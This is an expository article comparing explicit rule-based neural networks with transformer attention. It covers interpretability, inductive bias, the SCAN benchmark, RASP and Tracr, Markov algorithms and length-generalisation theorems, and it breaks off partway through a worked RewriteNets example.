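# Explicit rules and attention weights in neural sequence models: evidence on interpretability and generalisation

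## Explicit rules and attention weights: what the comparison is about

A neural sequence model takes in an ordered list of symbols, such as the words of a sentence, and produces another list or a prediction of the next symbol. Most current models are transformers, which pass information between positions in the sequence by taking weighted averages. A transformer computes these weights from a very large set of trained numbers, which come with no description in words of what the model does. A smaller line of research builds networks around operations that a person can state, such as replacing one pattern with another, applying a grammar rule, or looking up a value in a table.

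Two questions about such networks are whether they are easier to interpret and audit than networks that spread their computation over dense weights, and whether their built-in structure helps them on inputs unlike their training data. Researchers who build other kinds of networks have hoped for the same benefits. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, suggested that its attention mechanism could make models more interpretable. They also chose their method of encoding word order partly because it might let the model handle sequences longer than those in training.

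### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned during training. Vaswani and colleagues used 512 numbers per token in their base model. They then added a second vector that depends only on the token's position, because the model would otherwise have no information about token order.

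The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The feed-forward block multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each block adds its output to the vector already at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers get earlier results only through it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of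 each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel (eight in the original model). Within a head, three trained matrices convert the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. To compute the output at some position, the head does the following:

1. It takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it may draw on.
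2. It divides each product by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a key. Without the division the products grow with *d* and softmax becomes hard to train.
3. It applies softmax, which gives one attention weight per position.
4. It averages the values in those proportions, and a further matrix maps the average back into the residual stream.

The word "weight" has two meanings here. The model's weights are the entries of the matrices, which training sets once. An attention weight is the share of the average that one position gives to another, and the head computes it again for each input. Softmax never returns exactly zero for a finite score, so every available position contributes something, which is why this is called dense attention.

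### One string, two mechanisms

Take the string A B D and a single head at the third position, with invented numbers. Let the query for D be (1, 1, 1, 1), and let the keys for A, B and D be (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. The attention weights are therefore 0.665 for A, 0.245 for B and 0.090 for D. Now let the values be (1, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B and (1, 1) for D. The head's output is

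0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 2.54).

An inspector who looked only at the attention weights would report that D draws mainly on A. Yet most of the output's size comes from B, because B's value vector is ten times as long as A's. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that attention weights alone don't reflect the magnitude of the vectors they multiply. The three weights also don't show what the two output numbers stand for, what later layers do with them, or which weights the head would compute for A B B. An inspector has to examine the matrices for that. Elhage and colleagues found that the query and key matrices determine which positions a head draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what it carries over.

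A rewrite rule replaces one pattern of symbols with another wherever the pattern occurs. For example, the rule A B → C turns the string A B D into C D. The procedure reads from the left, replaces A B with C, and copies D because it does not match the pattern. The same procedure turns A A B D A B into A C D C. Anyone who knows the rule can predict its effect on any string, of any length, whereas the attention weights for one input do not allow such predictions for other inputs.

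The rule alone is still incomplete. Suppose a second rule is B D → E. In A B D, both patterns match and they share the B, so the answer is C D or A E depending on which rule takes precedence. The result also depends on the number of passes. The rule A B → B turns A A B into A B after one pass, and into B if it is applied until nothing matches. A list of rules therefore describes a system's behaviour only together with a policy for conflicts and repetition, and in a trained network that policy may depend on numbers that are no easier to interpret than attention weights. A rule also doesn't indicate what its symbols mean or whether the replacement is right for the task.

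### How explicit is explicit?

Explicit structure means an operation that the architecture fixes in a form a person can state, such as a rewrite rule, a grammar rule or a discrete lookup. Taken loosely, this definition also covers attention, since the four steps above are fixed and easy enough to state. But a person cannot easily state the effect of the trained matrices inside those steps. So it matters how much of the *learned* part a person can read, and designs differ a good deal on this.

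*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) suggests giving a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step while updating an internal state) a separate function for each modifier or connective, and letting it learn when to apply each one. An inspector could then read every function and still not know why the network chose one. *RewriteNets* (Vejendla, 2026) proposes networks that follow a fixed procedure of matching, choosing, replacing and copying. Their patterns and replacements are learned vectors, so reading a rule means finding the words whose embeddings lie near them. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes a design at the discrete end of the range, Transformer Programs, which are transformers trained under constraints that allow an exact conversion into Python code.

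### Readable, understood, faithful, verified

People who call a model interpretable may mean any of four properties, and a model can have some without the others.

A person may be able to state what each part of a model means without understanding the whole. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) calls transparency of individual components decomposability and transparency of the entire model simulatability. Elhage and colleagues found the first without the second in transformers with a single attention layer and no feed-forward blocks. They multiplied the matrices out until every entry had a plain meaning, such as how much an earlier token raises the probability of a certain next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. They compared the result to a large database and concluded that there is "far too much there for one to hold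 the model in their head."

Elhage and colleagues still found the readable parts useful for identifying a class of errors that would be puzzling from the model's outputs alone. An attention head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head stores the link to the earlier word and the link to the next word in separate matrices, so it cannot represent all three words together.

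An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. A plausible explanation may not be faithful, so the test is to intervene on the part it names and see whether the output changes as predicted. In the invented head above, if "D draws mainly on A" were a faithful account of the output, deleting A's term from the average should change the output most. Deleting it changes the output from (0.755, 2.54) to (0.090, 2.54), a shift of 0.665, while deleting B's term gives (0.755, 0.090), a shift of 2.45. The explanation therefore fails, at least if the size of the shift is what matters for the layers that follow. A Transformer Program avoids this difficulty because, according to Friedman and colleagues, the extracted Python is functionally identical to the network, so the explanation and the model are the same computation.

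A model's behaviour is verified when a proof, or a search through every case, has established that the model meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated range. Exact, readable code does not guarantee this. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) applied a formal verifier to Transformer Programs and found violations of the task specification even in programs that had scored perfectly on sampled tests. These correctness checks covered only small input domains because verification takes a lot of computation.

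An audit here means a check against a stated requirement, and it can use any of these properties. An auditor may inspect the computation, search for counterexamples, or attempt a proof.

### Inductive bias

The second question is about unfamiliar inputs. In any learning from examples, different solutions can fit the same examples and disagree on new inputs. Suppose a learner is trained on "walk twice" with the output WALK WALK and "look twice" with the output LOOK LOOK. One solution repeats whatever comes before "twice". Another stores the two pairs in a table and prints WALK for anything else. Both fit the data perfectly, but given "run twice", the first prints RUN RUN and the second prints WALK, and the training pairs don't determine which is right.

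A learner's inductive bias determines which generalisation it chooses when several fit the training examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes an early definition by Mitchell, who called bias "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the training examples. The term is neutral in this sense. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) cites the no-free-lunch theorem as showing that any generalisation requires some such preference, and that every learner will do better on some distributions and worse on others.

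Rule-based networks and transformers therefore both have biases. The same work lists the biases of common architectures, and for attention it gives permutation equivariance, which means that shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way. This is why Vaswani and colleagues had to add position vectors. The comparison is between two biases, and it is still an open question which one suits which inputs.

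Biases also differ in strength. An architecture can rule out some solutions entirely, for example by representing only a limited set of rules, or it can allow every solution but prefer some. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls the milder kind a soft inductive bias and favours it, arguing that it lets a model keep a flexible range of solutions without overfitting. Building rules into a network is risky because the network can't learn a pattern that the rules can't express, however much data it is trained on.

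### Three ways for a test to be unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution generalisation is correct performance on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. A random split of a dataset does not test it, because both parts come from the same distribution.

Test sequences may differ from training sequences in length, as when a model trains on sequences of up to 20 symbols and is tested on sequences of 40. They may also differ in nesting depth, with structures nested more deeply than any in training. Length and depth can vary separately. For example, the bracket string ()()() has six symbols and a depth of one, while (()) has four symbols and a depth of two. Tests of compositional generalisation instead use new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. A mechanism that copes with one of these differences may fail on another, so a result on length is weak evidence about nesting.

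### The SCAN benchmark

Much of the experimental work on this subject uses SCAN, a set of navigation commands that Lake and Baroni created. The learner must translate a command in simplified English into a sequence of actions. There are 13 input words and six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). Every command has exactly one correct translation.

| Command | Correct output | What the modifier or connective does |
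|---|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP | "left" puts one turn before the action |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP | "twice" repeats the whole phrase it applies to; "thrice" gives three copies |
| walk opposite left | LTURN LTURN WALK | "opposite" puts two turns before the action |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP | "around" performs the action after each of four turns |
| look after walk | WALK LOOK | "after" reverses the order; "and" keeps it |

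The interpretation function translates "walk opposite left" as the translation of "turn opposite left" followed by that of "walk". The first part becomes LTURN LTURN and the second becomes WALK, so the agent turns left twice to face backward and then takes a step. This sequence differs from those for "walk left" (LTURN WALK) and "walk right" (RTURN WALK).

SCAN's grammar is small enough that its commands can be counted by hand. The four action verbs can each take "left" or "right", which together with "turn left" and "turn right" makes ten directed phrases. Each of the ten also has an "opposite" form and an "around" form, and the four bare verbs bring the total to 34. Each of the 34 can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102 phrases. A command is one phrase, or two joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands, the figure that Lake and Baroni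 report. The grammar has no recursion, so SCAN cannot test how models handle ever deeper nesting.

Lake and Baroni divided these commands into training and test sets in several ways. The random split uses 80% of the commands for training. The length split trains on all 16,990 commands whose output has at most 22 actions and tests on the remaining 3,920, whose outputs have 24 to 48 actions. Length here refers to the output, since no command exceeds nine words and a four-word command such as "jump around left thrice" already requires 24 actions. The length split also keeps some combinations of phrases out of training. For example, the test command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" requires 25 actions, and Lake and Baroni point out that no training command joins an "around … twice" phrase to an "opposite … thrice" phrase.

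Another split tests new combinations directly. The learner is trained on "jump" only as a single-word command, but on every other verb in all its uses. It must then carry out "jump twice", "jump opposite left" and other commands containing "jump". Lake and Baroni ran the same test with "turn left" as the isolated command. Later researchers added a split that withholds the phrase "around right" from training. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) describes this split alongside the others.

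Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, some with an early form of attention. The best accuracy was 99.8% on the random split, 20.8% on the length split, 90.3% on compositions of "turn left" and 1.2% on compositions of "jump". They traced the difference between "turn left" and "jump" to the training data, where LTURN appears in the outputs of many other commands, such as "walk left", but JUMP appears only in the output of "jump". Part of the failure on length came from stopping too soon, since the best network's accuracy rose to 60.2% when the experimenters supplied the correct output length.

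These figures describe recurrent networks trained from scratch in 2017 and don't limit what later models can do. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) attempted the length split without any training, using one prompt with 8 worked examples of breaking a command into shorter ones and another with 14 examples of translating them. Those 14 were meant to cover the meaning of every SCAN construction, so the method tests whether a language model can apply the rules more than whether it can discover them.

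SCAN also favours networks with explicit rules. It was generated from a grammar and a set of substitution rules, so a network built to apply substitution rules starts with a bias that fits it. Success on SCAN shows that this bias can work on data generated by such rules, but it is much weaker evidence about natural language.

### Why one answer does not settle the other

A program might translate "walk opposite left" by the rule "put one left turn before the action". This rule is as easy to read as the correct one, and it is a faithful explanation if the program really runs it. But the program is wrong on every command that contains "opposite left".

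An auditor can also know exactly where a network is right without knowing how it works. Because SCAN is finite, the auditor could run all 20,910 commands through an opaque network and compare each output with the correct one. Even a high accuracy score is a poor guide to the mechanism. In the "turn left" test, Lake and Baroni examined a typical run of one network and found 45 errors, all in commands that joined plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another instruction. The network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

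Readable structure can lead to reliable behaviour, but it takes several steps. If a network computes SCAN's actual interpretation function, longer outputs present no new problem, since "thrice" means the same thing in a long command as in a short one. *What Accuracy Hides* treats three requirements as separate. The architecture must be able to represent the function (expressivity). Training must find it (trainability), and may settle on a different rule even when the architecture can represent the right one. Finally, someone must check that training found the right function (verifiability).

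## What proofs show about rules, attention and longer inputs

Most proofs about transformers concern expressivity, meaning which functions a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights. A few concern which functions a learner would find and how long its training inputs would have to be. Both kinds need a way to write a transformer's computation as a program, because it is much easier to prove things about programs than about matrices of trained weights.

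### RASP and the histogram program

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A RASP program takes a sequence of *n* items and returns another sequence of *n* items. It starts from the input itself (`tokens`) and the list of positions 0, 1, 2 and so on (`indices`), and it builds new sequences with three kinds of operation:

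- An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately, as in [1, 2, 3] + [4, 5, 6] = [5, 7, 9]. This is the work of the feed-forward block.
- `select` compares every position with every other and records which pairs satisfy a condition, in an *n* × *n* table of true and false. This is the work of queries and keys.
- `aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence, and at each position averages the entries that the position's row selects. If a row selects the first two entries of [10, 20, 30], the result there is 15. This is the weighted average of an attention head, with equal weights on the selected positions and zero elsewhere.

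Dense attention can come very close to those zeros, since a score gap of 20 makes an unselected position's weight about two billionths of a selected one's. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

The histogram program counts how often each item occurs in the input. It takes two lines:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same)
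```

On the input [1, 5, 1, 2], the first line compares each token with all four tokens and produces the true/false rows below. The second line counts the trues in each row.

| Position | Token | Row of `same` | `hist` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | T F T F | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | F T F F | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | T F T F | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | F F F T | 1 |

The answer is [2, 1, 2, 1]. Counting is not one of the three basic operations, and averaging alone loses the count, since the average of two ones equals the average of a single one. Adding a start marker § in front of the input solves this. Every position selects the marker as well as its own matches, then averages over a sequence that has 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. A position holding the token 1 selects three positions, one of which is the marker, so its average is 1/3. An element-wise step inverts this and subtracts one, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. For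 the token 5, the average is 1/2 and the result is 1. Weiss and colleagues use the same kind of inversion to compute the length of a sequence.

Weiss and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on a harder version of the task, which asks how many distinct items share each item's frequency. It reached 99.9% accuracy, with attention patterns that resembled the program's. But the training rewarded the network for matching the program's attention patterns as well as for correct outputs, so the result is better evidence that a transformer can adopt a given program than that it would discover one. They do report that transformers trained only for correct outputs occasionally arrive at the RASP solution.

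### Compiling rules into transformer weights

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that converts a RASP program into the weights of a standard transformer without any training. The transformer has no layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include. Tracr first represents the program as a graph with one node per operation and works out which values each node can take. It then translates each node separately. A `select` becomes the combined query and key matrix of an attention head, the matching `aggregate` becomes the combined value and output matrix, and an element-wise operation becomes a feed-forward block that works as a lookup table or a piecewise linear approximation. For `selector_width`, Tracr inserts one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. Finally, it assigns the pieces to layers so that each result is ready before a later step uses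 it, connects them through the residual stream, and writes out the matrices.

Each variable of the program has directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses. One compiled model, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input encoding, one records whether the current token is an "x", and the last holds the answer. An inspector can read every number in such a model. Lindner and colleagues caution that compiled models are "not necessarily realistic". When they used gradient descent to compress some of these models into fewer dimensions, the compressed networks dropped unneeded variables and stored the less important ones in overlapping directions. The same program can therefore be easy or hard to read in a transformer, depending on how its variables are stored.

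Tracr starts from a language designed to fit attention, while *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) starts from a much older idea, the production system. A production system is a list of condition-action rules that share a workspace. When the contents of the workspace meet a rule's condition, its action may add or delete information there. In the simplest case, the rules run repeatedly in a fixed order until a stopping condition holds.

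Smolensky and colleagues use a task in which a system must infer a template from one example and apply it to new material. Given that "the program was translated by a compiler" maps to "translated (a compiler, the program)", the system must turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The template, "*x* was *V* by *y*" → "*V* (*y*, *x*)", should work just as well on strings of random symbols. They write the rules for this task in a production language called PSL. They then translate PSL into instructions for an abstract machine whose cells exchange information through symbolic queries, keys and values, and translate those instructions into the weight matrices of an attention-only transformer with discrete attention. They deliberately kept each rule simple enough to have an exact counterpart in the network. A condition can only require that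 certain variables have certain values, and an action can only write values into variables.

Attention can therefore carry out explicit rules, and people can completely understand a transformer that a person designed. Neither compiler shows that training finds weights that carry out such rules. Smolensky and colleagues leave open how training produces networks with this ability. Their construction also uses a modified transformer, so it can suggest hypotheses about ordinary language models but does not describe them. Whether programs can be recovered from trained transformers is an empirical question.

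### Ordered rewrite rules can express any computation

Rewrite rules also have an expressivity result, which dates from the 1950s. It concerns Markov algorithms, which are ordered lists of rewrite rules with a policy for applying them. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) defines the policy. Each step takes the first rule in the list whose pattern occurs in the string and replaces the leftmost occurrence. The process repeats until a special stopping rule is applied or no rule applies. The list order and the leftmost policy determine which rule applies and where, which a set of rules alone does not.

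Two rules are enough to tell whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's, a task known as PARITY:

1. b → (nothing)
2. aa → (nothing)

On "abaab", rule 1 removes the first b to give "aaab", then the other b to give "aaa". Rule 1 no longer applies, so rule 2 removes a pair and leaves "a". No rule applies to "a", and the leftover letter means the number of a's was odd. An even number leaves an empty string. The rules work at every length because the procedure repeats them as often as needed.

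Markov algorithms are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation that a computer program can. The usual proof imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape of symbols while changing its internal state. A string represents the tape, with a letter for the current state just before the symbol being read. The machine's instructions then become local replacements. For example, "in state *q*, on reading 1, write 0, move right and enter state *r*" becomes *q*1 → 0*r*. Moves to the left need one rule for each symbol that could stand on the left, and extra rules lengthen the tape at its ends. The list of rules stays finite, and running it reproduces the machine's computation step by step.

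Universality does not establish whether a model will learn the rules. A long list that stores each training string with its answer fits any finite set of PARITY examples as well as the two rules above do, and universality gives no reason to prefer either. Vejendla's theorem about what RewriteNets can express has the same limitation.

Finding out what training does requires experiments, even for a single rewriting step. Zhang and colleagues gave small transformers a rule and a string and trained them to output the string after one replacement. With a million training examples in total, models trained on fewer than 300 different rules never applied new rules successfully, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change happened sharply at around 400 rules. The networks all had the same architecture, and therefore the same expressive power. The variety of their training data determined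 which ones learned the general operation.

### The RASP conjecture

For transformers there is at least a hypothesis about which programs training finds. A transformer without position vectors already defines a function on inputs of every length, so if short examples lead it to the right algorithm, longer inputs come for free. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjecture that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on a task when a short RASP program solves it at all lengths. They state three conditions:

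- Realizability: a single transformer can represent the correct next-token function at every input length.
- Simplicity: the solution can be written in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP.
- Diversity: the training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then goes wrong on longer inputs.

RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. Its numbers are small integers. A program may compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but may not do arithmetic on positions. This rules out "go to the middle of the string". Position vectors learned for that operation on strings of 20 tokens would probably not work on strings of 50.

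Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on four tasks that they could solve with simple RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent item, sorting, and copying a string without repeated tokens. The models generalised well to longer inputs on all four. Counting models trained on lengths of 60 or more were nearly perfect at lengths up to 150. The models failed to generalise on three tasks for which the researchers could find no simple program (addition, PARITY and copying a string with repeated tokens). For addition and PARITY, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

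With seven tasks, this could be a coincidence. The better evidence comes from changing a task so that a short program exists. PARITY requires a running state, which a model can't update token by token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. If the model writes the running parity into its output after each 1 in the input, each pass has only one update to make. With this format and input labels that make positions easy to find, most training runs solved PARITY at length 50 after training on lengths above 35. Writing the digits of a sum in reverse order had a similar effect on addition, because each carry then depends on the digit just written. As the conjecture predicted, intermediate steps can also make generalisation worse. This happened when the task was to find the most frequent item, where the steps that look natural to a person require a longer RASP-L program than the original task.

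*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) treats copying, PARITY and addition as one RASP-L step applied many times. Its model repeats the same layers, with the number of repetitions depending on the problem, and the paper reports better length generalisation than its baselines.

The conjecture has weak points. Zhou and colleagues call it phenomenological because it predicts which tasks models will succeed at without claiming that the trained weights implement the RASP-L program. Failing to find a short program also does not prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes the inference that a task with a short program is easy to learn, arguing that a large, randomly initialised transformer mixes many computations chaotically until one happens to improve its performance.

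### A theorem about an idealised learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised procedure that replaces ordinary training. For each context size *n*, the procedure considers the transformers that reproduce the target function exactly on all inputs of length up to *n*/2, and picks one that minimises, or nearly minimises, a complexity penalty. The penalty covers the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, and the size of the weights. It also discourages attention between distant positions that depends on position alone. The network's width is unrestricted.

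The theorem covers transformers with no position encoding and transformers with a learned vector for each position, like those in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. For the second kind, Huang and colleagues add a condition that they regard as substantive. The contribution of position must depend only on the distance between two positions, so that the network runs the same algorithm wherever the task appears in its context.

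Each context size may have a different transformer, so the proof represents the whole series with one mathematical construct, the Limit Transformer, which has unlimited context and which nobody trains or runs. Its position vectors must repeat with a fixed period, and any further effect of position on attention must depend only on the distance between tokens and vanish beyond a fixed range. Under these restrictions, it can attend to the previous token or distinguish odd from even positions, but it can't pick out the middle of an arbitrarily long string.

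The theorem states that two things are equivalent:

1. Some Limit Transformer with these two restrictions computes the target function.
2. The procedure produces transformers whose complexity stays below a fixed bound, and from some context size *N*₀ onwards every one of them is correct on all inputs that fit in its context, including those longer than *n*/2.

Because complexity is bounded, the procedure has only finitely many underlying algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm gives a wrong output on some input of finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include such an input for every wrong algorithm, only correct algorithms remain.

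Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a variant of RASP based on counting, to find out which tasks qualify. Its programs can count the earlier positions that meet a condition; add, subtract and compare counts; and combine true/false results. They proved that every C-RASP program whose positional operations obey the two restrictions has an equivalent Limit Transformer, so the guarantee applies to these programs.

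One predicted success is MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether a string has more a's than b's. Its program is a single comparison, #a > #b, where #a and #b are the numbers of a's and b's so far.

Theory predicts that transformers will fail to copy arbitrary strings as inputs get longer. Huang and colleagues proved that when an input of length 2*N* is split in half, a restricted Limit Transformer can compute everything in the second half from that half and a message of only *C* log *N* bits about the first, where *C* does not depend on *N*. An arbitrary string of *N* letters from a two-letter alphabet contains *N* bits. For *N* = 1,000, the message has about 10*C* bits and the string has 1,000. The gap keeps growing with *N*, so no fixed *C* is enough. If no token repeats, copying becomes possible, because the network can find the one earlier occurrence of the current token and output the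 token that followed it.

The prediction of failure is weaker than the prediction of success. For copying, the theorem implies that the procedure's solutions must grow more complex without limit as inputs get longer, but it doesn't rule out that they are still correct at twice the training length. Huang and colleagues can rule out success only if the test inputs may be longer than the training inputs by an arbitrary factor.

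Their experiments agreed with both predictions. They trained transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. Of 17 formal languages from an earlier benchmark, they had found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four. They also failed on PARITY, which has no C-RASP program of the required kind. PARITY is a clear example of a function that transformers can represent but tend not to learn.

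### How long is long enough?

The theorem gives no value for *N*₀. It also assumes a perfect fit to every short input and a penalty that ordinary training doesn't include. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP the standard formalism for this kind of work, and notes that the guarantees for C-RASP and an extension, C\*-RASP, both assume an idealised learner.

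Researchers have tried in several papers to calculate how long training inputs must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) report in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that Chen, Ma and Li found bounds in 2025 for one-layer C-RASP programs and a restricted class of two-layer programs. For MAJORITY with one-layer programs, strings up to a length quadratic in the program's constants are enough. Yang and colleagues then proved that no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP in general, even for programs with two layers.

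They argue by contradiction. Suppose a learner could calculate a length *L* such that any two programs of a given size that disagree on some string also disagree on one of length *L* or less. Running both programs on all strings up to length *L* would then show whether they are equivalent. But C-RASP can encode multiplication by forcing the blocks of a string to have equal sizes. For any polynomial equation, there is therefore a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide this for all equations, as the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem showed, so no algorithm can compute *L*.

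This result covers transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. If attention rounds too, as on real hardware, Yang and colleagues prove that a bound exists and is exponential in the size of the model. The bound can't be improved in the worst case, because a network with *p* bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 2^*p* a's, and no string shorter than 2^*p* distinguishes it from a network that rejects everything.

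A second difficulty for the C-RASP account was an apparent counterexample, a bounded version of PARITY that accepts only strings with an even number of a's up to a limit *k*, such as 50. A C-RASP program can list the permitted counts (zero, two, four and so on), so the theory predicts that transformers will generalise to longer inputs, but they fail to do so. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the size of the program. The list grows in proportion to *k*, while a program that only checks for more than *k* a's needs about log *k* symbols to store *k*. For two fragments of C-RASP, they prove that a number of training strings exponential in the program's size is sufficient for generalisation. This number is exponential in *k* for bounded PARITY and polynomial in *k* for the simple check, on which their transformers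 generalised almost perfectly.

The explanation fits the observations but doesn't prove them, because an upper bound on the necessary data doesn't show that transformers need that much. The bound also assumes a special training set of all accepted strings with a short compressed description, and some of these strings are exponentially long. The explanation does change how to read the C-RASP hypothesis, because it makes the length of a program more important than whether one exists. The simplicity condition of Zhou and colleagues was already based on this idea.

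With a limited budget, should training use more strings or longer ones? Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. Their main learner samples weights at random until it finds a setting that fits all the training strings. As such a transformer reads a string, it passes through a series of internal stages and never returns to an earlier one. If two transformers differ only at a late stage, short strings never reveal it. For *N* random training strings of length up to *K*, their bound on the error at any greater length has the form

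error ≤ constant / (*N* × *a*(*K*)),

where the constant depends on the sizes of the learner and the target. The factor *a*(*K*) is the probability of at least *C* successes in *K* independent trials, each with a success chance of one over the alphabet size, and *C* is a bound on the number of stages.

With a two-letter alphabet and an invented value of 10 for *C*, *a*(*K*) is 1/1,024 at *K* = 10 and 0.59 at *K* = 20. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 therefore cuts the number of strings that the guarantee requires by a factor of about 600. Doubling it again, to 40, reduces the number further, but by less than a factor of two. Henry and colleagues report that their experiments support the predicted advantage of longer strings.

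For realistic models, *C* is far too large for the guarantee to apply. *C* is the smaller of two expressions. The first exceeds 10³¹³ with 16-bit numbers and heads 64 entries wide. The second exceeds 10²⁵ with six layers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even if its constant is set to 1. The bound is still useful for understanding the trade-off between length and number.

### What is learned and what can be checked

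Attention can represent explicit rules, so expressive power is not a reason to build them into a network's architecture. Compilers can translate such rules into attention weights, and a transformer that feeds its own output back in can repeat a step as often as a Markov algorithm does. A transformer is more limited in a single pass, but so is any rewriting network that stops after a fixed number of passes.

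A better argument for built-in rules would be about learning. PARITY takes two rewrite rules but has no suitable C-RASP program, so a learner that prefers short lists of rewrite rules would have a bias better suited to PARITY than the transformer's. Neither Turing-completeness nor the theorem of Huang and colleagues, which is about transformers, establishes that a trained rewriting network has this preference.

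The proofs show limits on checking both rule-based and attention-based models. No algorithm can decide for every Markov algorithm whether it will ever stop, however readable its rules are. It is also impossible to decide for every C-RASP program whether some input makes it accept, so no general method can confirm that a program never accepts a forbidden input. Zetzsche and colleagues show that this second question is decidable for the fragment of C-RASP that matches fixed-precision transformers, but it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. A guarantee that covers inputs of every length therefore depends on limiting what the model can express. Without such a limit, readable rules can be harder to verify than the unreadable weights of a more limited model.

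## Networks built to apply rewrite rules

Two recent designs make it possible to test whether training finds useful rewrite rules. RewriteNets store rules as learned vectors inside each layer and apply many of them at once. The Neural Rewriting System simplifies a formula piece by piece, using one trained network to choose the piece and another to work out its value. Both designs reportedly achieve high accuracy on inputs unlike their training data, although one language model did better than the Neural Rewriting System on some formulas. However, the published description of RewriteNets cannot account for their reported results.

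### How a RewriteNets layer works

Vejendla introduced RewriteNets in a six-page conference paper in December 2025. A layer receives a sequence of token vectors and holds a fixed number of rules. Each rule has a pattern and a replacement, both short series of vectors that training adjusts.

The layer first slides every pattern along the sequence and scores how well it fits at each position, an operation known as convolution. The score of rule *r* at position *i* is

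*s*(*i*, *r*) = Σ sim(*x*(*i* + *k* − 1), *p*(*r*, *k*)), summed over *k* = 1, …, *L*,

where *x*(*j*) is the token vector at position *j*, *p*(*r*, *k*) is the *k*-th vector of the rule's pattern, *L* is the length of the pattern, and sim is a measure of similarity such as the dot product. The matching is fuzzy, because any token whose vector lies close to the pattern's vector gets a high score.

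Take the string A B D again, with the rules A B → C and B D → E. Let the invented vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and D = (−1, −1) serve both as embeddings and as pattern entries. At position 1, where the tokens are A and B, the first rule scores 1 + 1 = 2. The full set of scores is:

| | A B → C | B D → E |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 (A B) | 2 | −1 |
| Position 2 (B D) | −1 | 3 |

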